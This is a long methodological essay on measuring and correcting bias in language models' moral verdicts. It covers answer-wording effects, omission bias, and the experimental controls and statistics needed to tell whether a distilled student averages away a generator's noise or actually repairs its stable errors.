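Suppose a model says "yes" to the first question 60 percent of the time and "no" to the second 90 percent of the time. A pull towards "no" lowers its support under the first question and raises it under the second. Adding the two probabilities largely cancels this pull, so z estimates the model's stance. Here z is 0.5, on a scale from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour). Subtracting them cancels the stance, so b estimates the pull. Here b is −0.3, a moderate pull towards "no". Swapping the two probabilities leaves z unchanged and reverses the sign of b, so z is called the symmetric part and b the antisymmetric part.

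The same arithmetic applies to Lee and colleagues' pairs. Supporting the deer's death means answering "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, so p₊ is a, p₋ is 1 − o, and b is a + o − 1, which is the difference in the table above with its sign reversed. Gemma's 54-point lean towards inaction could therefore equally be a pull towards "no" (b = −0.54), and the paired dilemmas alone can't show which it is.

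To find out what such pulls consist of, Huang gave ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families 20 established moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person for others. The models were tested in 23 configurations, most of which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering, for a total of 1.35 million trials. Besides reversing the questions, Huang varied which answer appeared first and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The models also rated each course of action on numerical scales, which gave a separate estimate of their stance.

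Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest apparent bias, at −0.91, where −1 would mean answering "no" every time. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. When the answers had neutral labels, the model had no detectable preference for rejecting what a question proposed (+0.04). Huang got usable answers from only some of the planned trials with this model, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but most of the apparent bias came from the wording of the answers rather than from any moral view.

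GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. At its lowest reasoning setting, its apparent bias was −0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With neutral labels, it showed a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. A yes/no question can hide this because affirming the proposal always means saying "yes", so a bias towards one can offset a bias against the other. The bias towards affirming appeared with every set of labels that Huang tested in full, and more reasoning only reduced it to +0.22.

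Format matters most when a model is close to undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s), p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here θ is the model's stance according to its ratings, m is the strength of the pull, s is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. With a pull towards "no" of m = −0.2 and s = 0.1, a model whose stance is 0.1, barely in favour, supports the action 27 percent of the time under one question and 95 percent under the other. A model whose stance is 0.8 supports it more than 99 percent of the time under both.

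In Lee and colleagues' results, the average rate of double "no" was 30 percent on the dilemmas that divided the simulated philosophers, but only about 12 percent on a sample of the rest. Lee and colleagues expected this because they think difficult choices encourage inaction. A constant pull towards the word "no" could also explain the difference, since it would have more effect on dilemmas where a model is undecided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a related pattern in the forum stories. The more a model's verdicts varied on the original story, the more easily a rewrite changed them.

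Omission bias in language models may still be real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both studies, and the bias towards "no" that Huang measured is far larger than the model's 17-point lean towards inaction, but the studies used different dilemmas and questions. A direct test would add versions in which "yes" means standing by, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" If models still favoured inaction, a preference for answering "no" could not be the cause.

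Developers face the same problem when they collect training data. If they always ask "Was the narrator at fault?" and the generator is biased towards answering "no", it will clear too many narrators. The student will learn this as leniency, a shared bias, even though it came from how the question was asked. Asking half the time whether the narrator was blameless would largely cancel this effect. Developers could also let the generator answer in its own words. When Huang did this and had other models transcribe the decisions, transcribers from two model families agreed on 99.3 percent of the responses. The median correlation between the resulting stances and the models' numerical ratings was 0.87.

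Huang's method assumes that approving and opposing are opposites. Someone with no view about the deer could truthfully say that they neither approve nor oppose, and the formula would record a bias towards answering "no".

### Variation as honest uncertainty

A generator that splits 70 to 30 on the tea story may be responding to a close call, but separating noise from bias assumes that such variation is worthless. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how people and language models allocate kidneys, and treats indecision as a possible sign of unresolved moral conflict. The models expressed indecision much less often than people did. If a generator's varying answers are the only trace of its uncertainty, a student that always outputs "not at fault" has lost that information.

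However, a verdict drawn at random doesn't show how uncertain the model was. If 100 people submit the tea story, about 70 will be told that they were not at fault and about 30 that they were. If the generator instead stated its credence (its degree of belief), for instance "probably not at fault, but I'm only about 70 percent sure", all 100 people would get the same, more informative answer.

The difference also affects what someone should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A physician, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, B and C each have an expected value of 0, and A has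 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though she is certain it isn't the best drug.

To reach this answer, she has to keep both possibilities in mind while she decides. She would never reach it by picking the drug most likely to be best or by drawing lots between B and C. Likewise, the narrator of the tea story might do well to apologize briefly for the nudging, since an apology would help if he was at fault and do little harm if he was not. An adviser that settles on "not at fault" has no reason to suggest an apology.

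Jill is uncertain about facts, whereas the tea story involves uncertainty about morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory extends to moral uncertainty. Whether or not it does, a stated credence is more useful than a random verdict.

The objection therefore applies to forcing a student to give one verdict, not to averaging itself. A student that learned the 70 to 30 split and reported it would remove the sampling noise and keep the information. The developer would first have to check that the split reflects a credence, because part of it may come from the question format, which has the largest effect on close cases. The split is better evidence of real doubt if it persists when the question is reversed and matches the generator's stated confidence.

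Evaluators can also make the problem worse by rewarding certainty. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* scores decisiveness as 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over versions of a dilemma with rising stakes. Its rationale is that nobody can predict or morally account for a choice that is effectively a coin flip. A 70 to 30 split scores 0.16, while an averaging student scores 1 whether or not its verdict is right. This measure may suit a system that has to act, but it penalises an adviser for justified uncertainty.

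### Error or disagreement

Calling a stable departure from the reference verdict an error assumes that the reference is right. Snoswell and colleagues think it usually isn't safe to assume this, because reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. They consider moral ground truth generally unattainable outside extreme cases. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, rest on adequate reasons and agree across similar cases, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

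Moral philosophers have a standard method for handling conflicts between verdicts, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium* that it begins with considered judgments, those people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Philosophers then look for principles that would explain these judgments. Where judgments and principles conflict, they may revise either one until the two agree, and even firm convictions are only "provisional fixed points" in this process.

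On this approach, a reference verdict deserves some weight but can be wrong. Suppose the reference clears the narrator of the tea story and the generator always blames him. A developer might find that the generator consistently blames people who second-guess what other adults choose to eat or drink. If that principle holds up in other cases and against counterarguments, the reference verdict may need to change. By contrast, no plausible principle explains why a guest may leave a wedding to walk a dog but not to feed a cat. A departure from the reference is better described as an error when nothing supports it except the generator's own verdict.

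Careful people can still reach different reflective equilibria. Knight, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, recommends finding where they diverged and asking whether one side made a worse decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified, and an evaluator could accept either verdict. If 120 of a generator's 200 apparent stable errors fell on such cases, the repair rate should count only the other 80.

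The people who supply reference verdicts need testing too. Knight describes a study in which the order and framing of cases influenced the judgments of professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. If a reference panel answers "no" to both versions of the deer case, its verdicts are a poor standard for judging whether a student has overcome omission bias.

### Coherent and wrong

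Coherence can't fully replace reference verdicts. Critics of reflective equilibrium object that its result may be coherent but false. Knight discusses a person who starts from the considered judgment that morality requires killing at random and adjusts everything else to fit it. Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, call a version of this worry the "Garbage-In, Garbage-Out" objection. Knight replies that reflecting on a wide range of principles and arguments makes a view more credible, but concedes that someone with a fixed enough commitment could still hold it afterward.

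In practice, coherence and accuracy often go together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) links them in theory and in experiments with language models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured the connection on questions with known answers. One question was whether a textile plant would close, given reports from a source that might be careful or careless. Seven models estimated the probability of closure directly. In separate queries, they estimated the chance that the source was careful and the chance of closure in each case. By the rules of probability, these separate estimates imply a probability of closure, and any gap between it and the direct answer is an incoherence.

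Potash repeated some questions in three wordings to subtract the part of the gap due to phrasing. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from unstable answers, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings. An evaluator can detect this kind of stable inconsistency without an answer key.

Within each model, the direct answers with large gaps were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with small gaps. Some connection is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the coherent answers were still off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 on the log-odds scale, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50 percent. Some of that error came from questions that described the evidence in words such as "usually", which the models had to turn into numbers.

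A moral judge could be much further off and still be coherent. Suppose a generator finds every narrator blameless, in every sample and in both the first and third person. It answers "no" when asked whether the narrator was at fault and "yes" when asked whether the narrator was blameless. Its noise is zero and its answers never conflict. To detect its bias, an evaluator would need at least one story in which everyone agrees that the narrator did something wrong.

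## Which experimental comparisons separate noise reduction from correction?

Suppose a developer has collected moral cases with reference verdicts that few people would dispute. A generator judges 65 percent of the cases correctly, and a student trained on its verdicts judges 70 percent correctly. The developer wants to know whether the student has only averaged away sampling noise or has also corrected some of the generator's stable errors.

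Several comparisons together can separate noise reduction from correction, though no single one can. Researchers have used most of them separately, mainly on mathematics and factual questions. Combining them into one experiment on moral verdicts is a proposal, and a few of the steps are also new.

### The generator's majority vote

The most important comparison is between the student and the generator's majority vote, rather than the generator's single answers. The developer asks the generator about each test case many times, say 51, and takes the most frequent verdict. If the student does no better than this vote, the developer could have matched its accuracy without training anything.

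Averaging alone can produce gains of this size. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge which country each of 50 texts about state institutions favoured. A single combination of model, wording and temperature agreed with the majority of nine human raters on 76.3 percent of the texts, on average. Averaging over the models and temperatures raised this to 80 percent without further training. Some of that gain may come from pooling three models with different errors, so a vote among one generator's answers might gain less.

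The student should also be tested with voting. The table shows why, using the generator that is right 80 percent of the time on 70 cases and 30 percent of the time on the other 30.

| Model | Single answer | Majority of 51 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 65% | 70% |
| Student that averages on every case | 70% | 70% |
| Student that averages only on the 70 easier cases | 79% | 70% |
| Student that repairs ten stable errors | 70% | 80% |

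If the developer compared only the students' single answers with the generator's vote, the student that repaired ten stable errors would seem to have achieved nothing, because noise in its answers hides the repairs. The student that scores 79 percent would seem to have corrected something, although its modal verdicts all match the generator's. It is always right on the 70 easier cases and right by chance 30 percent of the time on the others. Comparing each student's vote with the generator's vote avoids both mistakes.

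Piratla and colleagues used a related test that needs no reference verdicts. They proved that as the variability of two sets of answers falls, the sets agree more often if they have the same most frequent answer. If their most frequent answers differ, agreement falls towards zero. They then increased the number of answers in each vote from one to ten to see whether agreement rose or fell.

A developer could compare a student with its generator using the same test that was used to compare one model's answers in two languages. Suppose both answer "not at fault" to the tea story 70 percent of the time. Their single answers agree 58 percent of the time, and their majority verdicts from 15 answers each agree about 90 percent of the time. If the student instead favours "at fault" by 70 to 30, agreement falls from 42 percent for single answers to about 10 percent for majority verdicts. Whether agreement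 rises or falls with majority voting therefore shows whether training has changed the modal verdict. The developer needs a reference verdict only to decide whether the change was an improvement.

### Temperature, reasoning and wording

Querying the generator once at temperature zero is a useful extra baseline because it requires one query instead of 51. It doesn't replace the vote, because the answer at temperature zero is not always the most common verdict. For example, the two differed when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the founding date of Kreeda Bharti.

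Suppose the generator reasons before it answers, and starts its reasoning about the tea story in one of three ways. It starts with the girlfriend's feelings 40 percent of the time and concludes "at fault". It starts with the narrator's good intentions 30 percent of the time and with the medical risk the other 30 percent, and in both cases concludes "not at fault". The modal verdict is therefore "not at fault", but at temperature zero the generator always takes the likeliest opening and answers "at fault".

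Sampling temperature can have a negligible effect on results averaged over many questions. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured how much models gain from writing out their reasoning. Switching five models from temperature zero to 0.7 on 500 mathematics questions changed the measured gains by less than one percentage point. But answers to particular questions can differ even when the averages are similar, so an evaluator has to find stable errors case by case.

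Some providers also make this baseline impossible to run because they don't let users set the temperature. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested how far 205 models can count and repeated part of the test on ten of them. Nine of those ten offer no temperature control.

The generator and the student should answer under the same conditions. If an evaluator sampled the generator at a temperature of 1 and the student at 0.5, a perfect copy would seem to have improved, because the lower temperature turns a 70 to 30 split into about 84 to 16. Both models should also have the same reasoning allowance, or none. Lee and colleagues roughly halved the rate of double "no" answers just by asking models to think step by step, so a student that reasons at length may look less biased than a generator that answers in one word.

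The developer should test both models with several wordings, including reversed questions such as "Was the narrator blameless?" If an evaluator uses one fixed wording for every case, the student may do better only because that wording suits it, and adding more cases won't reveal this. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Messing found that the usual margin of error was less than half as wide as it should have been, because it ignored the choice of wording and model.

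If the models answer in free text, another model usually has to act as a judge and extract the verdict, and the choice of judge also affects the results. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, disagreements between three such judges about particular items accounted for 44 percent of the variance, while wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5 percent. The same judges should read both models' answers, without knowing which model wrote them.

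### The student before training

A pretrained student may already answer correctly some cases that its generator gets wrong. To check this, the developer tests the student on the same cases before distillation, again taking a majority vote. If the student was already right on nine of the ten cases it appears to have corrected, distillation corrected at most one of them.

In the experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the largest student was far ahead of its teacher even before training. They also trained the teacher on its own labels, which suggests that any distillation experiment could include a student trained on its own majority votes as a control. This student gets the same practice with the task but learns nothing from the generator. If it corrects the same errors as a student trained on the generator's verdicts, those verdicts did not cause the correction.

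An untrained model can also fail for reasons unrelated to judgment. It might discuss the tea story thoughtfully without saying "at fault" or "not at fault", and an automatic scorer would count this as an error. Training then raises the score just by teaching the student to answer in the expected form.

This effect can be large. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, adding worked examples to the prompt improved scores on a set of difficult reasoning tasks by 21.72 percentage points, but by only 1.42 points when the researchers scored the answers by content. The examples had mostly taught the format, and strict compliance with it rose from 56 to 99 percent.

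These were examples in a prompt, but training on thousands of uniform verdicts could easily have the same effect. The developer can address this by scoring answers by content and separately reporting how many contain a usable verdict. A further proposed control is to train another copy of the student on non-moral questions with the same two-option format. Any gain this copy makes on the moral cases comes from the format or from general practice, not from the generator's moral verdicts.

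### One verdict, a majority or the full split

Next, the developer changes only the training labels. One group of students trains on a single sampled verdict per case, another on the majority of k verdicts, and a third on the full verdict probabilities, such as 70 to 30 for the tea story. Increasing k removes noise from the labels but leaves the generator's stable errors in place.

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, worked out the effect for linear regression, where a teacher gives numerical answers with random noise. Two of their theorems together imply that, when the student learns from the average of k answers,

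student's expected squared error = B + cσ²/k + N

- B is the squared difference between the teacher's noise-free predictions and the right ones.
- σ² is the variance of the teacher's answers, and c depends on the training and test cases.
- N is the noise in the reference answers.

Suppose a generator rates blame on a numerical scale, with B = 4, cσ² = 6 and N = 0. The student's error is 10 when it learns from one rating per case and 6 when it learns from the average of three. As k, the number of ratings averaged, grows, the error falls toward 4 but not below it. A developer could therefore train students at several values of k and estimate the error that would remain with unlimited ratings per case.

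Cui and Pei also tried this with small language models, distilling GPT-2 into DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. They scored each student by how similar its answers were to the reference answers, with a maximum score of 1. With one teacher response per question, the average similarity was 0.319. Averaging three responses raised it to 0.352, and averaging five raised it to 0.365.

These gains fit the theory, but the experiment measured text similarity, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers became right. The paper also reports that "systematic noise" fell from 0.173 to 0.136. This term means the noise that distillation adds, not the teacher's bias, so the fall isn't evidence that a student corrected its teacher.

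Verdicts behave a little differently from numbers because a majority vote replaces the average. In the example of the 100 cases, the accuracy of the labels peaks at nine votes per case and then falls towards 70 percent. The different accounts of the student's improvement then make different predictions:

- If the student only averages, its majority vote settles at the generator's own long-run vote, and the repair rate stays at zero.
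- If correct verdicts on similar cases outvote isolated errors, the student's vote stays above the generator's even when k is large. There is then almost no sampling noise left in the labels, so averaging can't explain the gap.
- If the student inherits a shared bias, a larger k makes the bias more pronounced. With one verdict per case, 30 percent of the labels on the difficult cases are right by luck. With the majority of 51, almost none are.

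Another check is to train the student on the generator's full probabilities. A student that reproduces a 70 to 30 split is right exactly as often as its generator when sampled at a temperature of 1, so pure averaging predicts no gain in single answers. The gain should appear only in the majority vote or at a low temperature, as it did when Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on their simulated experts. If the student gives better single answers at temperature 1, it has either changed some of the probabilities for the better or failed to reproduce them. The developer can tell which by comparing the student's splits with the generator's.

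One label condition may also do better than another for the purely statistical reason that it makes better use of the same verdicts. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) compares training on every label with training on the majority label, for cases that several people have labelled. In its mathematical models, keeping every label is more efficient if the student's assumptions about the labellers are correct, but the majority vote is more robust if those assumptions are wrong.

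The query budget also complicates the comparison, because a developer can use 10,000 queries to collect one verdict on each of 10,000 cases or ten verdicts on each of 1,000. The developer should hold the number of cases fixed to study label noise, and hold the number of queries fixed to find out which method makes better use of them.

Each condition also needs several students, because students trained on different samples of the generator's verdicts can make different errors. Cui and Pei call this variation between students inter-student uncertainty, and the spread of one student's answers intra-student uncertainty. In their language-model experiments, averaging the teacher's responses did not reduce the variation between students, which was 0.015 with one response and 0.017 with five. Small random changes to a student's starting point increased this variation considerably.

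The order of the training cases can also affect the results. Wilson and colleagues gave their two training runs identical problems at every step, so only the rewards differed. After ten steps, the advantage of training with the answer key was still smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A developer who trains only one student per condition could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the labels.

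### Planting known errors

All these comparisons could still mislead if the method is flawed. The best safeguard is to test it on an artificial generator with errors the developer planted.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the study in which GPT-4 learned from GPT-2's labels, compares random and systematic label errors in an appendix. The researchers took correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's error rate, choosing the flips at random or flipping the labels on the longest or shortest prompts. The labels were equally accurate in each version, but the students' results varied widely. Students often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random, but when the flips were on the longest prompts, they learned the errors faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. Wilson and colleagues found a similar contrast in the direction of training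 updates.

Another experiment in the appendix mixed both kinds of error. The students were simple classifiers that used all the internal features of a larger model, and the teacher used only some of them, so the students could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly. The students barely improved on the teacher. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the teacher's labels. Students trained on these noisier labels were almost as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips, so they had removed the noise but kept the teacher's stable errors.

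For moral verdicts, the planted errors should follow a moral rule instead of prompt length. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 training cases, the reference verdict blames someone for failing to act, such as a neighbour who saw smoke and called nobody. One artificial generator excuses all omissions, so it gets these 200 cases wrong and the rest right. Other generators flip 20 percent of verdicts at random. The table shows what an evaluator should find if the method works. The moral rule, the distinction between fresh and fixed flips, and the use of outside labels are proposals.

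| Artificial generator | If asked again about the same case | What the evaluator should find |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 20% of verdicts at random, afresh each time | Usually gives the right verdict | Noise reduction, with no stable errors to repair |
| Flips a fixed, random 20% of cases | Repeats the same error | Repair of many unrelated stable errors |
| Excuses all omissions (20% of cases) | Repeats the same error | Inherited bias |
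| Excuses all omissions, but outside labels correct the rule in training | Repeats the same error | Repair of errors on new omission cases |

With one stored verdict per case, random flips that are redrawn on every query produce training data indistinguishable from that produced by random flips that are fixed for each case. Students trained on either will do equally well. Their success counts as noise reduction if the generator's errors would have changed when it was asked again, and as correction of stable errors if it would have repeated them. If each label is instead the majority of k verdicts, the fresh flips disappear as k grows and the fixed ones remain, so the two kinds of training data become distinguishable.

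The developer should also test a generator that has both noise and systematic error. Suppose it excuses all omissions, and 20 percent of its answers are then flipped at random. Its single answers are right 68 percent of the time, and its modal verdicts are right 80 percent of the time. A student that reproduces these modal verdicts gains 12 points without correcting the omission bias. An evaluation method that counts this gain as overcoming the bias is not fit for use on a real generator.

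If the developer adds 50 correct outside labels for omission cases to the generator's 200 wrong ones, the student will probably still excuse omissions, because the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones. The developer has to discard the generator's labels for these cases or give the correct ones much more weight. Testing the student on new omission cases then shows whether it has dropped the rule or memorised the 50 exceptions.

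Training a student only on reference verdicts shows how much improvement is possible. Li and Cai distinguish three results, none of which implies the others: beating the labels a student learned from, beating the best of several teachers, and matching a student trained on clean labels. A student could beat its generator's vote and still fall well short of what the same model can learn from reference verdicts.

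A pretrained student may resist a planted rule because it has already learned that the neighbour should have called someone. The evaluator would then find repairs in an arm that was supposed to show inherited bias. Abreu and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts about fictional entities, which could not have appeared in GPT-2's earlier training data. A moral experiment could use the code of an imaginary club, with arbitrary duties that ordinary moral sense would not suggest. If the student repairs the planted error with ordinary cases but not with the club's code, its prior moral knowledge is the likely source of the repairs.

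The cases must not reveal the generator's verdict. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* added "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to each prompt, depending on the weak teacher's label. Students then closed only about 0.2 percent of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on true labels, compared with around 20 percent on the original tasks. A generator that also writes or summarises the stories may leave similar hints in how it describes the people involved.

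### New cases and fresh samples

A student may do well on its training cases because it has memorised the labels, so the main test needs cases that no student in the experiment has trained on. The developer samples the generator repeatedly on these held-out cases to find its stable errors.

Some held-out cases should be able to trigger the suspected bias but otherwise differ from the training stories. If the omissions in the training stories mostly involve neighbours and strangers, the test could include a nurse who doesn't correct a chart or a driver who doesn't brake. A student that also excuses the nurse and the driver has learned a general rule. Other test cases should be ones the bias can't affect, so that the developer can compare repairs in the two groups.

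The developer should define these groups before looking at the student's answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar comparison for mathematics. The researchers recorded which problems a model's initial majority vote had solved, and during training they separated the problems it solved again from those it solved for the first time. A Llama model again solved about 90 percent of the original set, along with some problems outside it. A total score would have combined these gains with the losses. For moral verdicts, the developer would count the generator's stable errors that the student corrects and the generator's correct verdicts that the student gets wrong.

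A developer needs one batch of samples to find the stable errors and a separate batch to test them. Suppose the generator is right 55 percent of the time on each of 100 close cases. Its modal verdict is right on all of them, so there are no stable errors to repair. But a majority of nine samples will be wrong on about 38 of the cases by chance. If the developer labels these 38 as stable errors and then samples the same generator nine more times on each, the majority will be right on about 24 of them. The generator would appear to have repaired about 62 percent of its stable errors without any training.

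The solution is to choose the cases using one batch of the generator's answers, then use a fresh batch to measure how many of them change by chance. To show that it corrects systematic error, the student has to repair clearly more cases than the fresh batch does. Wilson and colleagues similarly compared their repair rate with the effect of resampling. The verdicts used as training labels should not double as the first batch, because selecting training cases with wrong labels would favour cases on which the student had been taught the wrong answer.

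### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what each of four possible explanations of a higher score predicts for each comparison. "No difference" means a difference no larger than chance and resampling would produce. The predictions are idealised, and combining the comparisons in this way is again a proposal.

| Comparison | Pure averaging | Loss of case-specific errors | Correction of a shared bias | Change of answer format |
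|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, strict scoring | Student better | Student better | Student better | Student better |
| Single answers, scored by content | Student better | Student better | Student better | No difference |
| Student's vote against generator's vote, scored by content | No difference | Student better | Student better | No difference |
| Isolated stable errors on new cases | Remain | Student repairs some | Remain | Remain |
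| Stable errors on new cases that share the bias | Remain | Remain | Student repairs many | Remain |
| Majority labels, as k grows | Student's vote settles at generator's vote | Student's vote stays higher | Student's vote stays higher | Similar gain at every k, under strict scoring only |
| Full probabilities, single answers at temperature 1 | No difference | Student better | Student better | Student better under strict scoring only |

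The predictions for a shared bias assume that something supplies the correction. If the developer used no outside labels and the student still corrects omission errors, the first thing to check is the untrained student's verdicts. Training may also have brought out knowledge that the untrained student had but did not apply, so the student trained on its own votes is also a useful control.

Real students will usually fit more than one column. Suppose the generator makes 30 stable errors on new cases, of which 18 involve omissions and 12 have nothing in common. The student repairs six of the 12 and one of the 18. In a fresh batch from the generator, one error in each group appears to be repaired. The student has probably lost some case-specific errors but kept the omission bias. The overall repair rate of seven in 30 would not show this difference.

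A developer who can't train dozens of students can still test an existing one. For each of 500 held-out cases, the developer collects two batches of 25 short answers from the generator and one batch each from the trained and untrained student, for a total of 50,000. These are enough to estimate whether modal verdicts changed across the cases as a whole, and whether the student already held the new verdicts before training. To learn why the verdicts changed, the developer has to vary the labels and train again.

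## Which statistics show that a stable error has been corrected?

Suppose the developer now has ten answers from the generator and ten from the student on every held-out case. Counts from such small batches overstate a model's squared bias. They can also make some of a model's errors appear corrected when the model has not changed. Standard statistical methods address both problems, and most need only a second batch of answers.

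### Squared bias from ten answers

The squared bias on a case is (1 − p)², where p is the chance that a single answer is right. An evaluator can't observe p directly, so they estimate it with the observed share of right answers, p̂. If 3 of 10 answers are right, p̂ is 0.3 and the estimated squared bias is 0.7² = 0.490.

This figure is too high on average. Batches with an unusual number of wrong answers raise the square by more than lucky batches lower it, so if k is the number of answers,

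expected (1 − p̂)² = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)/k

The evaluator doesn't know the last term either, but can estimate it. On average, p̂(1 − p̂) is smaller than p(1 − p) by a factor of (k − 1)/k. Dividing it by k − 1 instead of k makes up for this exactly:

corrected squared bias = (1 − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1)

For 3 right answers in 10, the correction is 0.21/9, or about 0.023, and the squared bias falls from 0.490 to 0.467.

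Counting pairs of answers gives the same result and shows why the correction works. The squared bias is the chance that two independent answers are both wrong. Seven wrong answers among ten make 7 × 6 = 42 wrong pairs out of 10 × 9 = 90, or 0.467. The raw figure of 49 in 100 also pairs each answer with itself, and a wrong answer paired with itself always counts as a wrong pair. *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) multiplies the results of independent runs for the same reason. Its estimate is right on average with two or more runs, although any one estimate can be far from the true value.

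A theorem in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number. The squared distance between a confidence score and a model's true chance of answering a question correctly equals the score's average squared distance from single outcomes, minus the variance of those outcomes. If the confidence score is 1, squared bias is therefore the error rate minus the variance. With the small-sample adjustment, the variance in the example is 0.21 × 10/9 = 0.233, so squared bias is 0.700 − 0.233 = 0.467.

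For a single case the correction hardly matters, because an estimate from ten answers is typically off by about 0.2. Averaging over hundreds of cases cancels the random errors but leaves the overestimate. The generator that is right 80 percent of the time on 70 cases and 30 percent of the time on the other 30 has a squared bias of 0.175, but the raw estimate averages 0.210 with five answers per case and 0.179 with fifty. If an evaluator sampled this generator five times per case and a perfect copy of it fifty times, squared bias would seem to have fallen by 15 percent.

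Kohavi and Wolpert warned in 1996 that estimates from raw frequencies are biased, and showed how to correct the bias in their own estimates. Hägele and colleagues knew of no unbiased estimator for their measures, so they checked how many samples the measures needed to stabilize. The averages over all questions stabilized at about 30 samples, but the values for single questions did not necessarily do so. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a stable average alone which errors a student has corrected.

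### Repairs and breakages

The repair rate describes what happens to the generator's stable errors. Its counterpart, the breakage rate, is the share of cases with a right modal verdict from the generator on which the student's is wrong. Together they determine the change in the number of right modal verdicts:

change = repair rate × stable errors − breakage rate × stably right cases

Suppose the generator is stably wrong on 200 of 1,000 cases and right on the other 800. A student that corrects 30 percent of the stable errors gains 60 cases. If it also gets 7.5 percent of the other 800 wrong, it loses 60, and its modal verdicts are right no more often than the generator's. Even a low rate of new errors can cancel the gains here because the generator's right verdicts outnumber its stable errors by four to one.

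A student can also get a perfect repair rate without any insight. If the generator made all 200 errors by clearing someone whom the reference verdict blames, a student that blames everybody repairs them all. This shows up in the breakage rate, because the student also blames everybody whom the generator rightly cleared.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar turnover between successive versions of a model. Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 each answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times, and accuracy rose from 44.9 to 47.7 percent. The newer version did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. Cacioli classed a change as reliable if the difference in score, divided by the standard error of the difference, was above 1.96 or below −1.96. This measure comes from clinical psychology, where researchers use it to decide whether a patient has changed by more than the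 imprecision of a test would explain.

Cacioli used one standard error for all the questions, which is too lenient for those a model answers correctly about half the time. For the Qwen models, a difference of two correct answers out of ten counted as a reliable change. If both versions of a model answer a question correctly half the time, their scores will differ by at least that much by chance in about half of all comparisons. But the lenient threshold doesn't explain most of the turnover, because half of the reliable changes were 90 percentage points or more.

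Single answers are a poor substitute for repeated ones. Between two versions of Llama, the temperature-zero answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 329 questions, but 83 of these showed no reliable change across the ten samples. Of the 425 questions that did change reliably across the samples, 179 showed no such change at temperature zero.

### Errors that disappear on a second try

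If the generator gives the right verdict on a case 60 percent of the time, the majority of five answers will still be wrong about 32 percent of the time. When the evaluator samples five more answers from the same generator, the new majority will be right about 68 percent of the time, so a case that was never a stable error can look like one that has been corrected.

Cases selected for an unusually bad result tend to look better the next time, even if nothing is done to correct them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The table shows the results of applying five-vote majorities to 1,000 cases, of which 200 are real stable errors. The figures are averages, rounded to whole cases.

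| Generator's chance of being right | Cases | Recorded as stable errors | Right in a second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | 200 | 63 | 43 |
| 20% | 200 | 188 | 11 |

The evaluator records about 257 stable errors, and the unchanged generator then "repairs" 59 of them, or 23 percent. It also "breaks" 59 of the other 743 cases. The counts match because an unchanged model is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. So a large surplus of repairs over breakages is better evidence of change than a high repair rate alone.

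Repairing more cases than it breaks does not prove that a student has corrected a stable error. An averaging student, which always gives the verdict the generator is most likely to give, would appear to repair 69 cases and break only 12. All of its apparent repairs would be on cases where the generator is usually right but most of its five sampled verdicts were wrong.

More votes reduce the problem. When the generator is right 60 percent of the time on a case, the majority is wrong 15 percent of the time with 25 votes and 7 percent with 51. The evaluator can also require a clear margin, for instance by recording a stable error only when at most 8 of 25 answers are right. The same case is then recorded as a stable error in only 0.4 percent of draws. This rule identifies 95 percent of the cases where the generator is right 20 percent of the time, but only 68 percent of those where it is right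 30 percent of the time, so the resulting repair rate mostly describes the more consistent errors.

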